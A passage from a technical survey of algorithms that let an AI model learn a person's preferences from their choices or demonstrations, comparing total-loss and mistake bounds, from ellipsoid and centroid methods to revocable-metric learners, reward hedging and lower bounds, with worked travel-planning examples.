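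Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same *d* · log *T* bound by storing a *d* × *d* matrix instead of the constraints. Each update takes about *d*² operations, plus a step that moves the estimate back into the allowed range. They use the online Newton step, a standard method whose regret is logarithmic when the loss functions curve upwards. The losses here are linear, so the method adds a quadratic term to create the curvature. The quantity *q* = (θ* − *p*) · δ always lies between 0 and some constant *B*, so *q*² is at most *B* · *q*. The quadratic terms therefore add no more than a fifth of the total being bounded, and moving that fifth to the other side of the inequality leaves a bound of order *d* · log *T*.

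### Finite bounds, at a price

Gollapudi and colleagues also proved the first horizon-free bound for arbitrary action sets. The learner names the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the candidate set. The proof pads the candidate set with a layer of thickness *r*, as in the *d* · log *T* result, but matches the thickness to the size of each cut. If the candidate set has width *w* in the direction of the cut, a layer about *w*/(100*d*^(*d*+1)) thick ensures that the padded set's volume shrinks by at least a fixed fraction. The number of cuts at any one scale is therefore at most proportional to log(2/*r*), and each cut adds at most a multiple of *r* to the total loss. The sum over all scales is finite because *r* · log(2/*r*) shrinks quickly each time *r* halves.

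However, each cut removes only a tiny fraction, so the final bound is of order *d*^(2(*d*+1)). For ten considerations that is 10²², far too large to be useful. Gollapudi and colleagues had no lower bound showing that the method can lose this much, and they left open whether the plain centroid method has a total loss polynomial in *d*.

Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtained a smaller finite bound by restricting the tasks to those where the best action beats every other action by at least Δ times the distance between the two. The total loss is then of order 1/Δ². An opponent who can offer near-ties can make Δ arbitrarily small, which makes the bound useless.

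*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, February 2026) replaces the margin with a condition on the structure of the choices. Suppose the assistant plans sightseeing days by choosing four museums from a list of ten, and some museums are closed on some days. The hidden weights are the values the traveller places on each museum. A selection is optimal exactly when no swap of one chosen museum for an unchosen one would improve it. Sets of actions with this exchange property are called M-convex. The spanning trees of a network also form an M-convex set, but itineraries described by price, speed and comfort need not.

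For M-convex sets, only the ranking of the weights matters. If the traveller's selection differs from the assistant's, it reveals at least one pair of museums that the assistant ranked in the wrong order. An assistant that remembers every such pair and always uses a ranking consistent with them errs at most once per pair. With *d* museums, it therefore makes at most *d*(*d* − 1)/2 mistakes, or 45 for ten museums.

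Using the centroid of the remaining weight vectors is better. The *d*! possible rankings divide the cube of weight vectors into *d*! pieces of equal volume, and the piece with the true ranking is never removed. Each mistake removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume, so there are at most ln(*d*!)/0.459 mistakes. This bound is of order *d* · log *d*, and is 32 for ten museums. These counts include every suboptimal recommendation, however small its loss.

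In August 2026, Dewasurendra obtained the first finite bound of order *d* for arbitrary action sets. The method, described in "Learning when the AI is never told whether it was wrong", has many candidate tests vote on the available actions. It is impractical because the number of tests grows very quickly with *d* and *T*.

### A metric that records what the AI has learned

A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, reached a total loss bound of order *d* with about *d*² operations per task. Their algorithm keeps an estimate *p*, which starts at zero, and a *d* × *d* matrix *H*, which starts as the identity. They call *H* a metric because the proof uses it to measure distance, with more weight on directions where the AI has already received many corrections.

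For a correction in direction *u*, let *s* = √(*u* · *H*⁻¹*u*). This number is 1 if the direction is completely new, and it falls towards 0 as corrections in that direction accumulate. The algorithm then makes two updates:

*H*_new = *H* + (τ/*s*) *u u*ᵀ

*p*_new = *p* + α *H*_new⁻¹ *u*

The first stretches the metric along *u*. The second moves the estimate, taking longer steps in new directions than in familiar ones. The constants α and τ control the sizes of the step and the stretch. Dividing the stretch by *s* is new, and Cai and colleagues call it self-normalization.

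#### Why the total loss stays finite

The proof follows *D*, the distance between *p* and θ* as measured by the metric, so *D*² = (*p* − θ*) · *H*(*p* − θ*). Stretching the metric increases *D*² by (τ/*s*)*r*². Moving the estimate then changes it by −2α*r* plus a charge of at most α²*s*². Since *r* can never exceed *D* · *s*, the increase from stretching is at most τ*Dr*. If τ*D* ≤ α, this cancels no more than half of the gain from the step, so

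*D*²_new ≤ *D*² − α*r* + α²*s*².

Every costly error therefore brings the estimate closer to the true weights, apart from the charge α²*s*². Adding up all the rounds gives

α · (sum of all *r*) ≤ ρ² + α² · (sum of all *s*²).

For gradient descent, the corresponding term was η² every time, which is why its bound grew with *T*. Here the term depends on *s*², so we need to check whether the sum of all the *s*² is finite.

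With a single consideration, *H* is a number *h*, and *s*² = 1/*h*. Without self-normalization, each correction would add τ to *h*, so *h* would grow like τ*t*, *s*² would shrink like 1/(τ*t*), and the sum of *s*² would grow like log *T*. With self-normalization, each correction adds τ√*h* instead, so √*h* grows by about τ/2 each time. Then *s*² shrinks like 1/*t*², and its infinite sum is about 2/τ.

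In *d* dimensions the proof uses the trace of *H*^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√*h* over *d* perpendicular directions, where *h* is the stretch factor in each. The trace starts at *d*, since every *h* is 1 before any stretching, and it cannot fall below zero. Cai and colleagues show that each correction lowers it by at least τ*s*²/4, so the sum of all the *s*² cannot exceed 4*d*/τ for any horizon *T*. Earlier proofs used the log-determinant of *H*, which has no upper limit, so their bounds kept a factor of log *T*.

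Setting α = ρ/(2√3 *d*) and τ = 1/(6*d*) limits the combined charges to 2ρ². *D*² then never exceeds 3ρ², which ensures that τ*D* ≤ α throughout. The total cost in the game is at most 3ρ²/α = 6√3 *d*ρ, and doubling this for the unit ball gives

total loss ≤ 12√3 *d* ≈ 20.8*d*.

With 100 considerations, the limit on total loss is 2,078. The gradient-descent bound of 2√*T* is lower for roughly the first 1.08 million tasks, so a horizon-free bound can be weaker for a short deployment.

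Cogentic, an AI system that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, found the main result and produced the full proof from an initial prompt without further human input. The human authors proposed the problem, checked the proof and added extensions. In one extension, the total loss is at most 84*k* if the AI's actions and the person's differ in only *k* independent ways, even if nobody knows *k* in advance.

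### Undoing earlier updates

No learner can guarantee a total loss below √*d* on the unit ball (see "Errors that no learner can avoid, and when they occur"), so a gap remained between √*d* and *d*. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* closed this gap in September 2026. Its method uses matrices to compare every pair of available actions at several levels of precision. It then recommends an action at random, with probabilities chosen so that no available action beats the recommendation on average in these comparisons.

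The bound on the expected total loss is 2²¹√*d*, or about 2.1 million times √*d*. It is lower than 20.8*d* only when *d*, the number of considerations, exceeds ten billion. The result settled how the total loss has to grow with *d*, but the constant is too large for the bound to be a useful limit for any realistic assistant.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, October 2026) obtains a bound of order √*d* with a small constant by changing one feature of the algorithm of Cai and colleagues. In that algorithm, every stretch of the metric is permanent, and so is the increase it causes in the measured distance to θ*. To limit these increases, the stretches must be small, which forces the steps α to be of order ρ/*d*. The bound on the total loss is proportional to ρ²/α, so short steps make it large.

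Gupta and colleagues use longer steps, α = ρ/(3√*d*), and heavier stretches, with weight 1/(8*s*²), but they make each stretch temporary. When the algorithm makes a stretch, it stores the estimate's current position. If the estimate later moves 4α*s*² away from that position along the direction of the stretch, the algorithm removes the stretch from the metric. If this happens partway through a move, the estimate continues in a new direction under the lighter metric.

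Heavy stretches have to be temporary. Suppose θ* lies at the edge of the ball and every correction points straight towards it. If all the stretches were permanent, each would make the next step 8/9 as long, so the estimate could never move further than 9α = 3ρ/√*d*. With 100 considerations, it would cover at most 30% of the distance and lose at least 0.7ρ in every round. Revocation removes old stretches as the estimate advances, so the steps do not keep shrinking.

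#### How revocation lowers the bound

Making a stretch of weight γ adds γ · *a*² to the squared distance, where *a* is the gap between the estimate and θ* along *u* at that moment. Revoking it subtracts γ · *b*², where *b* is the gap at the time of revocation. In the difference, the *r*² terms cancel, leaving a term proportional to *r*. The rule for when to revoke keeps that term below α*r*, which is half the step's gain. The amount subtracted is also large enough to offset the α²*s*² term from the move that preceded the revoked stretch.

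Only stretches that the algorithm never revokes leave anything to pay, at most (9/8)α²*s*² each. Another trace argument, this time with the inverse of the metric built from these stretches alone, shows that their *s*² add up to at most 9*d*. So

α · (sum of all *r*) ≤ ρ² + (81/8)*d*α² = (17/8)ρ².

Dividing by α gives (51/8)ρ√*d* for the game. The total loss on the unit ball is at most twice that:

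total loss ≤ 12.75√*d* < 13√*d*.

With 100 considerations, the total loss is at most about 128 over any number of tasks. The loss on a single task can be as high as 2, so this total is equivalent to fewer than 64 of the worst possible recommendations. No learner can guarantee a total loss below 10.

The figure depends on the scale of the unit ball. If a developer scores all 100 features and weights from 0 to 1, the same theorem limits the total loss to 6,375, and one bad recommendation can add 100 to that total.

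An AI system called Colosseum, built on Gemini 4, also found this proof. The human authors verified and edited it, and all the results in the paper were confirmed in the proof-checking language Lean. A variant of the algorithm that skips very small stretches takes on the order of *d*² · log *T* operations per task on average. Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can achieve a bound of order √*d* with a running time per task that does not depend on *T*.

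The loss would fall further if the traveller also reported the exact size of every shortfall, because each report would give the AI an equation for the weights instead of an inequality. Cai and colleagues analyse a learner that always uses the shortest weight vector satisfying all the equations so far. Every error, however small, yields an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, so with *d* unknown weights there can be at most *d* errors. The total loss is at most 2√*d*, or 20 for 100 considerations. People can rarely put exact numbers on shortfalls, so the bound of 128, which requires only their choices, is the more practical guarantee.

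### Proper and improper learners

Like the ellipsoid and centroid methods, most of these learners are proper, meaning they act on an estimate fixed before the task arrives. An improper learner may use any rule to choose among the actions, and its choice need not be the best for any set of weights. Dewasurendra's vote and the randomized matrix method are improper. The table compares the methods for arbitrary action sets. The last column excludes the computation needed to find the best action for a given estimate.

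| Method | Total loss, up to a constant | Proper | Operations per task, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √*T* | yes | *d* |
| Circumcentre | *d*⁴ log *T* | yes | polynomial in *d* and *T* |
| Padded centroid | *d* log *T* | yes | polynomial in *d* and *T* |
| Online Newton step | *d* log *T* | yes | *d*², plus a projection |
| Centre of inner ellipsoid | *d*^(2(*d*+1)) | yes | polynomial in *d* and *T* |
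| Multiscale vote | *d* | no | *T* to a power of order *d* |
| Self-normalized metric | *d* | yes | *d*² |
| Multiscale matrix weights | √*d* | no | no polynomial bound |
| Revocable metric | √*d* | yes | *d*² log *T* on average |

Proper learners are easier to oversee because a reviewer can read the current weights, see that the assistant puts almost all the weight on price, and predict what it will recommend for a trip that nobody has requested yet. Between September and October 2026, it looked as if proper learners might have a larger total loss, since only an improper learner had reached order √*d*. Gupta and colleagues showed that a proper learner can match that bound up to a constant.

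The AI can keep its total loss low, or make few mistakes, without identifying the person's preferences, so the weights that a reviewer reads may still be wrong. On the unit ball, the proof guarantees only that the estimate stays within about 1.46 of θ*, whereas the all-zero starting estimate is already within 1 of θ*.

### Low total loss and few mistakes are different goals

A limit on the total loss also limits the number of mistakes, so the new algorithm can be compared with the ellipsoid and centroid methods from the previous section. Under the assumptions used for those methods, θ* can be up to √*d* from the origin, and two actions are still at most 2 apart. With ρ = √*d*, the bound of Gupta and colleagues gives a total loss of at most 12.75*d*.

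If the person again corrects only losses above ε, the algorithm updates only on those tasks, and the bound applies to their total loss. The algorithm therefore makes fewer than 12.75*d*/ε mistakes.

| Upper bound on mistakes | *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 | *d* = 10, ε = 0.01 | *d* = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid centre | 1,065 | 1,571 | 4,357 |
| Centroid | 80 | 131 | 161 |
| Revocable metric | 1,275 | 12,750 | 2,550 |

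The centroid method has by far the best guarantee on the number of mistakes, and its advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks, because its bound depends on log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. For total loss, the order is reversed. With ten considerations and feedback after every task, the revocable metric's total loss is at most 127.5. The centroid method's bound from the previous section was about 1,330 for a million tasks, and it keeps rising with log *T*.

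These upper bounds do not prove that the metric methods make more mistakes, but a simple example proves it for the algorithm of Cai and colleagues. Suppose there are ten features, each with a true weight of 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. An opponent offers a choice between an action that has only the first feature and an action with no features, and sets the known goal R so that the two tie under the AI's estimate. The AI picks the wrong one and loses 1. The correction raises its estimate of that weight by at most 0.091, so the opponent can cause at least ten mistakes before the loss falls to the tolerance. Repeating this for every feature causes at least 100 mistakes, more than the centroid method can make against any opponent. The centroid method makes only four mistakes per feature in this example because it halves the remaining range each time.

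Gupta and colleagues' algorithm moves faster, with a first step of 1/3 on this scale. Against the same weights, it makes five mistakes per consideration, including one after it overshoots, for a total of 50. Its true worst case may therefore be well below 1,275.

Which guarantee matters more depends on how harm accumulates. If an assistant wastes a little of someone's money on each booking, the total loss matters most. If every error above some threshold triggers a complaint or an investigation, a developer should prefer the centroid method, even though it requires more computation.

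### Counting errors of every size

A finite total loss still allows infinitely many small errors, so *Tight Regret Bound* does not claim that the number of suboptimal recommendations is finite. Kitaoka shows that this number is finite under the margin condition from the previous section, where γ is the guaranteed margin.

Choices among bounded whole-number quantities have such a margin if the person always has a unique best action, but the margin Kitaoka can guarantee may be extremely small. Suppose each action is a list of ten yes/no decisions, such as which of ten extras to add to a booking, and the weight vector has length at most 1. The guaranteed margin is then 1/(2⁹ · 10^4.5), or about 1 in 16 million.

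With this margin, Kitaoka's bounds for the online Newton step allow about 39 billion mistakes but limit the total loss to about 2,430. They differ because the mistake bound is proportional to 1/γ, while the loss bound depends only on log(1/γ). If that many mistakes occurred, most would have to be almost harmless. A later theorem by Gupta and colleagues lowers the limit on the total loss to 64 in this example, without using the margin, but gives no limit on the number of mistakes.

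The centroid method's count from the previous section is much better, even after adjusting it for the larger distances between these actions. No cut can remove any point within γ/*L* of the weight vector that provides the margin, where *L* is the largest distance between two actions. In the example *L* is √10. Starting from the unit ball, the number of mistakes is at most

*d* · ln(2*L*/γ) / 0.459,

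which comes to 402 for the ten yes/no decisions. Since the mistake count now depends on log(1/γ), it grows only polynomially with *d*, even though the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially. The price, again, is computing an approximate centroid after each of those mistakes.

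## Learning when the AI is never told whether it was wrong

Many requests to an AI have more than one good answer. If someone asks for an email declining an invitation, thousands of drafts would work. Suppose the assistant writes one, but the user sends their own version instead. The assistant has seen one good answer, but it cannot tell whether its own draft was bad or the user just preferred different wording.

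*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) calls this mistake-unknown feedback. The paper distinguishes it from mistake-known feedback, where the learner also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, and from set-valued feedback, where the learner sees every acceptable answer. The ellipsoid and centroid methods require the learner to be told about its mistakes. The gradient and metric methods do not, but they work only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is rarely realistic for an email.

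### Why simpler methods fail

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for any finite set of candidate reward functions. Its main example is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on questions paired with expert answers. In the simplest version, each answer is either good or bad under each candidate, and every demonstrated answer is good under the true reward function.

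An AI that picks any candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations so far can answer every new question wrongly. Suppose there are two candidates. Under the first, only "yes" is ever a good answer, while under the second both "yes" and "no" are good. If the first is true, every demonstration is "yes", which fits both candidates. The AI may therefore choose the second and answer "no" every time.

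Fine-tuning usually maximises likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, but this can also fail. Suppose 101 answers to a question are good under the true candidate and 100 under a false one, and the two lists share only the answer that the person always gives. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the false list gives that answer 1/100 of the time, while one that does the same over the true list gives it 1/101 of the time. Maximising likelihood therefore favours the first model, which is right only 1% of the time, however many demonstrations are used.

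Majority voting eventually works, but it can be very slow. With yes/no questions, every mistake eliminated at least half of the candidates. Suppose instead that there are 1,024 candidates and each task has two answers. Answer A is good under every remaining candidate except the true one, and answer B is good under all but two false candidates. A wins the vote, the person demonstrates B, and the AI can eliminate only those two candidates. By choosing a new pair each time, an opponent can force 511 mistakes.

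### Reward hedging

Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each candidate a weight. They call the approach reward hedging.

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each possible answer, the AI adds up the weights of the candidates under which it is good, and it gives the answer with the highest total.
3. The person demonstrates a good answer.
4. The AI deletes every candidate under which the demonstrated answer is bad. It doubles the weight of every candidate under which the demonstrated answer is good but its own was bad.

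The AI doubles these weights without knowing whether its answer was bad. In the example with 1,024 candidates, the true candidate has a weight of 2 after the first mistake, so A and B tie. If the AI picks A again, the weight rises to 4 and B wins from then on. The AI now makes at most two mistakes on the sequence that previously led to 511.

The general bound follows from the total weight, which never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the candidates under which only the demonstrated answer is good. Deletion removes at least the weight of those under which only the AI's answer is good. The second amount is at least as large as the first, because the AI chose the answer with the highest total. The true candidate is never deleted, and its weight doubles after every real mistake. After *M* mistakes its weight is 2^*M*, which cannot exceed the starting total |R|, the number of candidates. So

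number of mistakes ≤ log₂ |R|.

With 1,024 candidates, the bound is ten mistakes, the same as for the halving algorithm, even though the AI never learns when it was wrong. A softer update extends the result to losses of any size between 0 and 1, with a total loss of order log |R|. The bound holds for every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations, so the AI does not have to work out which one is true.

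Pour and colleagues also find the best possible mistake bound for infinite candidate sets, using trees like Littlestone's. The learner is wrong at every step of a standard mistake tree, but in the mistake-unknown version only the total number of wrong answers along each path matters. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) also explains why the standard proof does not work here. The proof shrinks the candidate set after each mistake, which a learner can do only if it can tell whether its answer was right.

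Not knowing about mistakes matters much more when realizability fails, meaning that none of the candidates is true. Pour and colleagues construct a set of three candidates that allows at most one mistake if one of them is true. If none is true, regret under mistake-unknown feedback can grow in proportion to *T*. Under mistake-known feedback, it grows no faster than √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor, and under set-valued feedback it stays constant. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer could therefore be very valuable for a deployed assistant.

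### Covering numbers

The bound log₂ |R| depends on how finely we distinguish the candidates. A reward model with *p* parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2^(32*p*) versions, so the bound is 32*p* mistakes. For real-valued parameters, the bound is infinite. Yet the differences between most of these versions hardly affect any decision.

In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, Dewasurendra (2026) defines the distance between two candidates as the largest difference between the losses they assign to any action in any task. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of candidates needed so that every candidate in the set lies within ε of one of them.

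The traveller will pay for an upgrade up to some limit *c* between 0 and 1. Changing *c* by 0.1 changes the loss from accepting or declining an offer by at most 0.1. Every possible limit is within 1/4 of either 0.25 or 0.75, so these two limits are enough for an accuracy of 1/4, and N(1/4) = 2. Four limits are enough for an accuracy of 1/8, and in general N(2^(−*j*−1)) = 2^*j*. If the traveller has a separate limit for each of *d* kinds of upgrade, the number becomes 2^(*jd*).

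An AI could choose one accuracy ε and apply reward hedging to the cover. At most log₂ N(ε) losses would then exceed 2ε. But the loss on every other task could still be as large as 2ε, so the total loss could reach log₂ N(ε) + 2ε*T*. Even with the best choice of ε, this total grows like *d* · log *T* when there are *d* unknown numbers.

### One vote at every accuracy

Dewasurendra removes the dependence on *T* by using every accuracy at once. For each level *j* = 1, 2, 3, ..., the algorithm takes a cover with accuracy 2^(−*j*−1) and turns each member into a test, which an action passes if its loss under that member is at most 2^(−*j*−1). The tests at level *j* split a starting weight of 2^(−*j*) equally, so the starting weights of all the tests sum to 1.

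The AI takes the action whose passed tests have the highest total weight across all levels. After the demonstration, it deletes every test that the demonstrated action fails, and doubles the weight of every test that the demonstrated action passes but the AI's own action fails. Separate votes at each level would not work, because they could favour different actions and the AI can take only one.

The proof has two lemmas. The first is that the total weight never rises, for the same reason as before.

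The second is that each level has a surviving test whose weight doubles after every large loss. Some member *h* of the cover is within 2^(−*j*−1) of the true preferences. The demonstrated action has a true loss of zero, so its loss under *h* is at most 2^(−*j*−1) and it passes the test. If the AI's action also passes, its true loss is at most 2^(−*j*−1) + 2^(−*j*−1) = 2^(−*j*). So whenever the true loss exceeds 2^(−*j*), the AI's action fails the test and the test's weight doubles.

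This test starts with a weight of 2^(−*j*)/N(2^(−*j*−1)). Let *M_j* be the number of tasks with a loss above 2^(−*j*). After that many doublings, the weight still cannot exceed 1, which gives

*M_j* ≤ log₂ N(2^(−*j*−1)) + *j*.

This mistake bound holds for every tolerance ε at once, so nobody has to choose ε in advance. For the traveller with one limit, at most 2*j* losses exceed 2^−*j*, which means at most two above 1/2, four above 1/4, and 20 above 1/1024.

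To bound the total loss, divide each loss into layers: the part between 1/2 and 1, the part between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. The layer just above 2^(−*j*) has a thickness of 2^(−*j*), and only *M_j* losses reach it. Adding up the layers gives

total loss ≤ Σ 2^(−*j*) · *M_j* ≤ Σ 2^(−*j*) · log₂ N(2^(−*j*−1)) + 2,

where the final 2 is the sum of *j* · 2^(−*j*) over all levels. For the traveller this comes to 4, or 2*d* + 2 with *d* separate limits, over any number of trips. More generally, if N(ε) is at most (*A*/ε)^*d* for some constant *A* ≥ 1, the total loss is at most *d*(log₂ *A* + 3) + 2.

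Dewasurendra also ran the algorithm for 512 tasks against an opponent that always chose the highest-loss error available from a fixed list. The total loss averaged 2.07. With a single accuracy, it averaged 88.92 at 1/4 and 21.32 at 1/32. The best single accuracy gave 2.00, but it could be identified only after seeing the results.

### Linear, low-rank and neural-network rewards

The bound depends on the family of rewards. The table gives it as a multiple of the largest possible loss on one task.

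| Reward family | Example | Limit on the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 weights | 461 |
| Low-rank | 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 | about 6,200 |
| Neural network | 1 billion parameters | at least 3 billion |

For linear rewards on the unit ball, where a single loss can be as high as 2, the limit with 100 weights is 923, compared with 128 for the revocable metric.

Low-rank rewards are common in recommendation systems. The reward is a matrix with a value for each combination of a user feature and an item feature, and a low rank means that a few underlying tastes explain the whole matrix. For an *m* × *n* matrix of rank *r*, the bound is of order *r*(*m* + *n*) times the largest loss. In the example, treating all 10,000 entries as separate weights would raise the bound from 6,200 to about 45,900.

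For a simple feed-forward network with *p* parameters, the bound is the largest loss times *p*(log₂(1 + *S*) + 3) + 2, where *S* measures how strongly a change in the parameters can affect the reward. Even if *S* were zero, an AI with a billion parameters could make the worst possible choice in three billion tasks without violating the guarantee. At ten million tasks a day, that would take 300 days. Realistic values of *S* weaken the bound further. For example, if each layer can double the size of its input, log₂(1 + *S*) is about 99 for a network with 100 layers, which raises the limit to roughly 100 billion tasks.

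A useful guarantee would require far fewer unknown quantities. Dewasurendra's linear bound keeps the total below the equivalent of 1,000 worst possible errors for up to about 217 unknown weights, and the bound for the revocable metric does so for up to about 24,600. A developer might therefore freeze a trained network and learn only how much each user values its final features. With 4,096 such features, suitably scaled, the revocable metric's bound equals about 408 worst possible errors. But this guarantee assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of those features.

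A large network may also have a much smaller covering number than its parameter count suggests. Dewasurendra's distance ignores differences that never affect a decision, such as a constant added to the reward of every answer to the same request. But it takes the largest difference over all possible requests, so two networks that disagree about a single bizarre request still count as far apart. Covering numbers based on typical requests would probably be smaller, but the worst-case proof cannot use them.

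### Running time and a test on film ratings

Even a modest number of unknown quantities makes the vote impractical to compute. For a traveller with ten limits and 1,000 trips, the finest level alone needs 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰. With one unknown quantity, the number of tests is proportional to *T* and the total running time to *T*².

Dewasurendra tried this one-dimensional case on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A standard model fitted to the ratings describes each user's tastes by a vector of two numbers. For the ten users with the most ratings, Dewasurendra kept the length of this vector and hid its direction, so the AI had one angle to learn. In each of 256 rounds, the AI chose from ten films the user had rated, then saw which of them the user had rated highest.

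The fitted model did not always rank the user's favourite film first. The AI therefore used a softer version of the vote, which reduces a test's weight instead of deleting the test when the demonstrated film fails it. With 4,810 tests per user, all ten runs took 1.62 seconds of processor time.

| Method | Mean total loss | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Multiscale vote | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Proper online learner | 7.74 | 5.49 |
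| User's highest-rated film | 14.82 | 13.78 |

The largest possible loss in one round was 1. The vote did better than the proper learner for seven of the ten users, and better than choosing the highest-rated films for all ten. But the experiment treated the fitted model as the user's true preferences, so when the user and the model disagreed, it counted the user's favourite as the error. The result shows that the algorithm can learn from inconsistent demonstrations, but not that people would prefer its choices to their own.

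### Producing something new each time

Some tasks also require every answer to be new. For example, a company may want product descriptions in its house style, which the AI knows only from published examples. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, model this as a game with a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of acceptable texts. In each round the AI produces a text that has not appeared in the examples, and an opponent then reveals another text from the true language. Nobody tells the AI whether its text was acceptable.

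Reward hedging applies directly if the examples so far count as part of the task and an answer is good only if it is new and in the language. With *n* candidate languages, the AI makes at most log₂ *n* (rounded down) mistakes. For every *n*, there is a set of *n* languages for which no algorithm can guarantee fewer.

Earlier research on language generation measured when the last mistake happens, which can be very late even if the AI makes few mistakes. Suppose two languages share exactly a million texts. An AI that uses only the shared texts makes no mistakes until they run out. It then has to guess, so it makes at most one mistake, but that mistake can come after a million rounds.

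With an infinite list of languages, no single bound on mistakes can cover them all, but the AI can favour those near the top. Kleinberg and colleagues give the *i*-th language a starting weight of 1/*i*² and double the number of languages under consideration each round. If the *i*-th language is the true one, the AI makes at most 3 log₂ *i* + 0.72 mistakes, or 60 for the millionth. This can delay the last mistake. They construct a list on which any algorithm that matches the best earlier guarantee for the time of the last mistake, up to a constant factor, must make at least *i* − 1 mistakes on the *i*-th language, or 999,999 on the millionth.

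The mistake bounds also don't account for how long the AI takes to find its next answer. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo, 2026) considers texts of *n* bits and languages defined by simple rules. Suppose the rule fixes the values of certain bits. The AI can note the positions where all the examples so far agree and produce a new text with the same values there. If no such text is left, the next example must differ in at least one of those positions, so the AI makes at most *n* mistakes.

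Now suppose the rule is that at least one of three particular bits must have a certain value. With 100 bits there are about 1.3 million such rules, so reward hedging makes only about 20 mistakes. But Jimenez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep both its running time and its number of mistakes polynomial in *n*, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. The AI can easily store a weight for every rule, but it is hard to find an unused text that satisfies the rules with the highest total weight. For this family, a few examples contain enough information to avoid most mistakes, but the AI cannot use it in a reasonable time.

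### Offering several answers

Except in the film test, every demonstration so far has been good. If the person sometimes demonstrates bad answers, the best general bound for an AI that gives one answer per task grows with √*T*. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that this growth disappears if the AI can offer two or more answers and only the best one counts.

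To see why, suppose that only one of two answers is good and the person demonstrates it 51% of the time. An AI that gives one answer must detect this slight bias, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the inverse square of the bias. An AI that can offer two answers doesn't need to detect the bias, because it can offer both.

For rewards that are either good or bad, the algorithm has the AI choose its *k* answers one at a time. Each time, the AI considers only the candidates under which none of its earlier choices is good, and picks the answer that is good under those with the greatest total weight. After the demonstration, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 + *k*/4 if the demonstrated answer is good under that candidate but none of the AI's answers is. It multiplies the weight by 3/4 if at least one of the AI's answers is good under the candidate but the demonstrated answer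 is not.

Let *D* be the total weight of the candidates that gain weight, and *U* the total weight of those that lose it. At each of the *k* choices, the AI could have picked the demonstrated answer but found one that added at least as much weight, so *U* ≥ *kD*. The update adds *kD*/4 and removes *U*/4, so once again the total weight never rises.

Each time the AI does worse than the person, the true candidate's weight grows by a factor of 1 + *k*/4, which is at least 1.5. Each time the AI does better, the weight shrinks by a factor of only 4/3. Since the weight cannot exceed |R|,

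regret against the demonstrations ≤ log |R| / log(1 + *k*/4) ≤ 2 log |R| / log *k*.

With 1,024 candidates, the first expression gives a bound of 17 for two answers and 5 for ten, over any number of tasks. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses a grid of thresholds, and a fine enough grid adds at most 1 to the bound. If every demonstration is good, Joshi and colleagues' version for *k* answers makes at most log |R| / log(*k* + 1) mistakes.

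Regret here compares the AI's best answer with the person's demonstration, not with the best answer available, so careless demonstrations set a low standard. The guarantee also assumes someone always picks the best of the *k* answers. A user choosing between draft emails can often do this, but an agent that must carry out a single action cannot offer alternatives. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much is lost when the choice is unreliable.

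## Errors that no learner can avoid, and when they occur

The guarantees so far are upper bounds, which show that some learner can keep its errors within a stated limit. A lower bound shows that no learner can do better than a stated limit. Mathematicians prove lower bounds by constructing tasks on which even a learner with unlimited computing power has to guess. The bounds in this section assume that all feedback is accurate (see "Noisy, mistaken, manipulated and changing human feedback" for what happens otherwise).

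### A total loss of √*d*

Suppose a traveller cares equally about *d* considerations, such as aisle or window seats, and a coin toss decides the direction of each preference. Every weight is either 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, so the weight vector has length 1. The first task offers two actions that differ only in the first consideration, where one has a feature value of 1 and the other −1. The second task does the same for the second consideration, and so on.

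When the AI meets a new consideration, its earlier feedback concerns only other considerations, so it picks the wrong action with probability 1/2. A wrong choice causes a loss of 2/√*d*, so the expected loss is 1/√*d* per task, or √*d* after *d* tasks. This is an average over all the travellers the coin tosses could produce, so for at least one of them the expected loss is √*d* or more. Later tasks cannot reduce this total, because a loss is never negative. Sakaue and colleagues devised this construction, and *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* adapts it to the recommendation problem.

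With 100 considerations, every learner loses at least 10 in the worst case. For a deterministic learner, this lower bound rises to 20, because an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict every choice and pick the traveller for whom all of them are wrong. The best learner so far, from Gupta and colleagues, is deterministic and loses at most 128, about six times the lower bound for deterministic learners.

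More informative feedback would not reduce this lower bound. Cai and colleagues point out that the argument still works if the person reports the exact size of each loss, because the AI has to choose before it gets the report. With such reports, a learner that always uses the shortest consistent weight vector loses at most 2√*d*, which equals the lower bound for deterministic learners.

Some published versions of this floor are of order *d* because they use a different scale. Dewasurendra lets every weight be as large as 1, so each wrong answer causes the largest loss possible on one task. With 100 considerations, the AI makes the worst possible choice 50 times on average. When the weight vector must lie in the unit ball, the AI also makes 50 errors, but each causes only a tenth of the largest possible loss.

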